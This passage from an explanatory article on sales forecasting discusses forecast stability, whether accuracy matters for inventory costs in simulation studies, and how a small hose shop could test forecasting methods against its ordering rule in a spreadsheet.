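Their simulation also shows a problem that no error measure captures. When a forecast changes a lot from month to month, so do the orders based on it, and suppliers have to cope with the swings. The variance of the monthly change in the twelve-month forecast was 88 times the variance of sales for the plain naive forecast and 11 times for MAPA. Qu (2026), in *Beyond Forecast Accuracy*, likewise argues for measuring stability and bias as well as accuracy. However, *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* simulates a seller who can order early or late, and finds that unstable forecasts don't affect profit if the seller waits for the last forecast before ordering.

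How much accuracy matters also depends on costs. In simulations on the M5 data, *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) found accuracy more relevant when holding stock is about as expensive as losing sales, or more so. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best for the business, especially for products that sell intermittently. An earlier simulation study, *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023), found that greater accuracy generally lowered stock costs but that improving the ordering rule could lower them further.

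*Error measures* recommends simulating the steps from forecast to decision, even in simplified form. The hose shop could do this in a spreadsheet by applying its ordering rule to each method's past forecasts and adding up what the shortages and leftovers would have cost. The total, in pounds, would account for the box size, the reserve and the difference in cost between having a hose too many and a hose too few.
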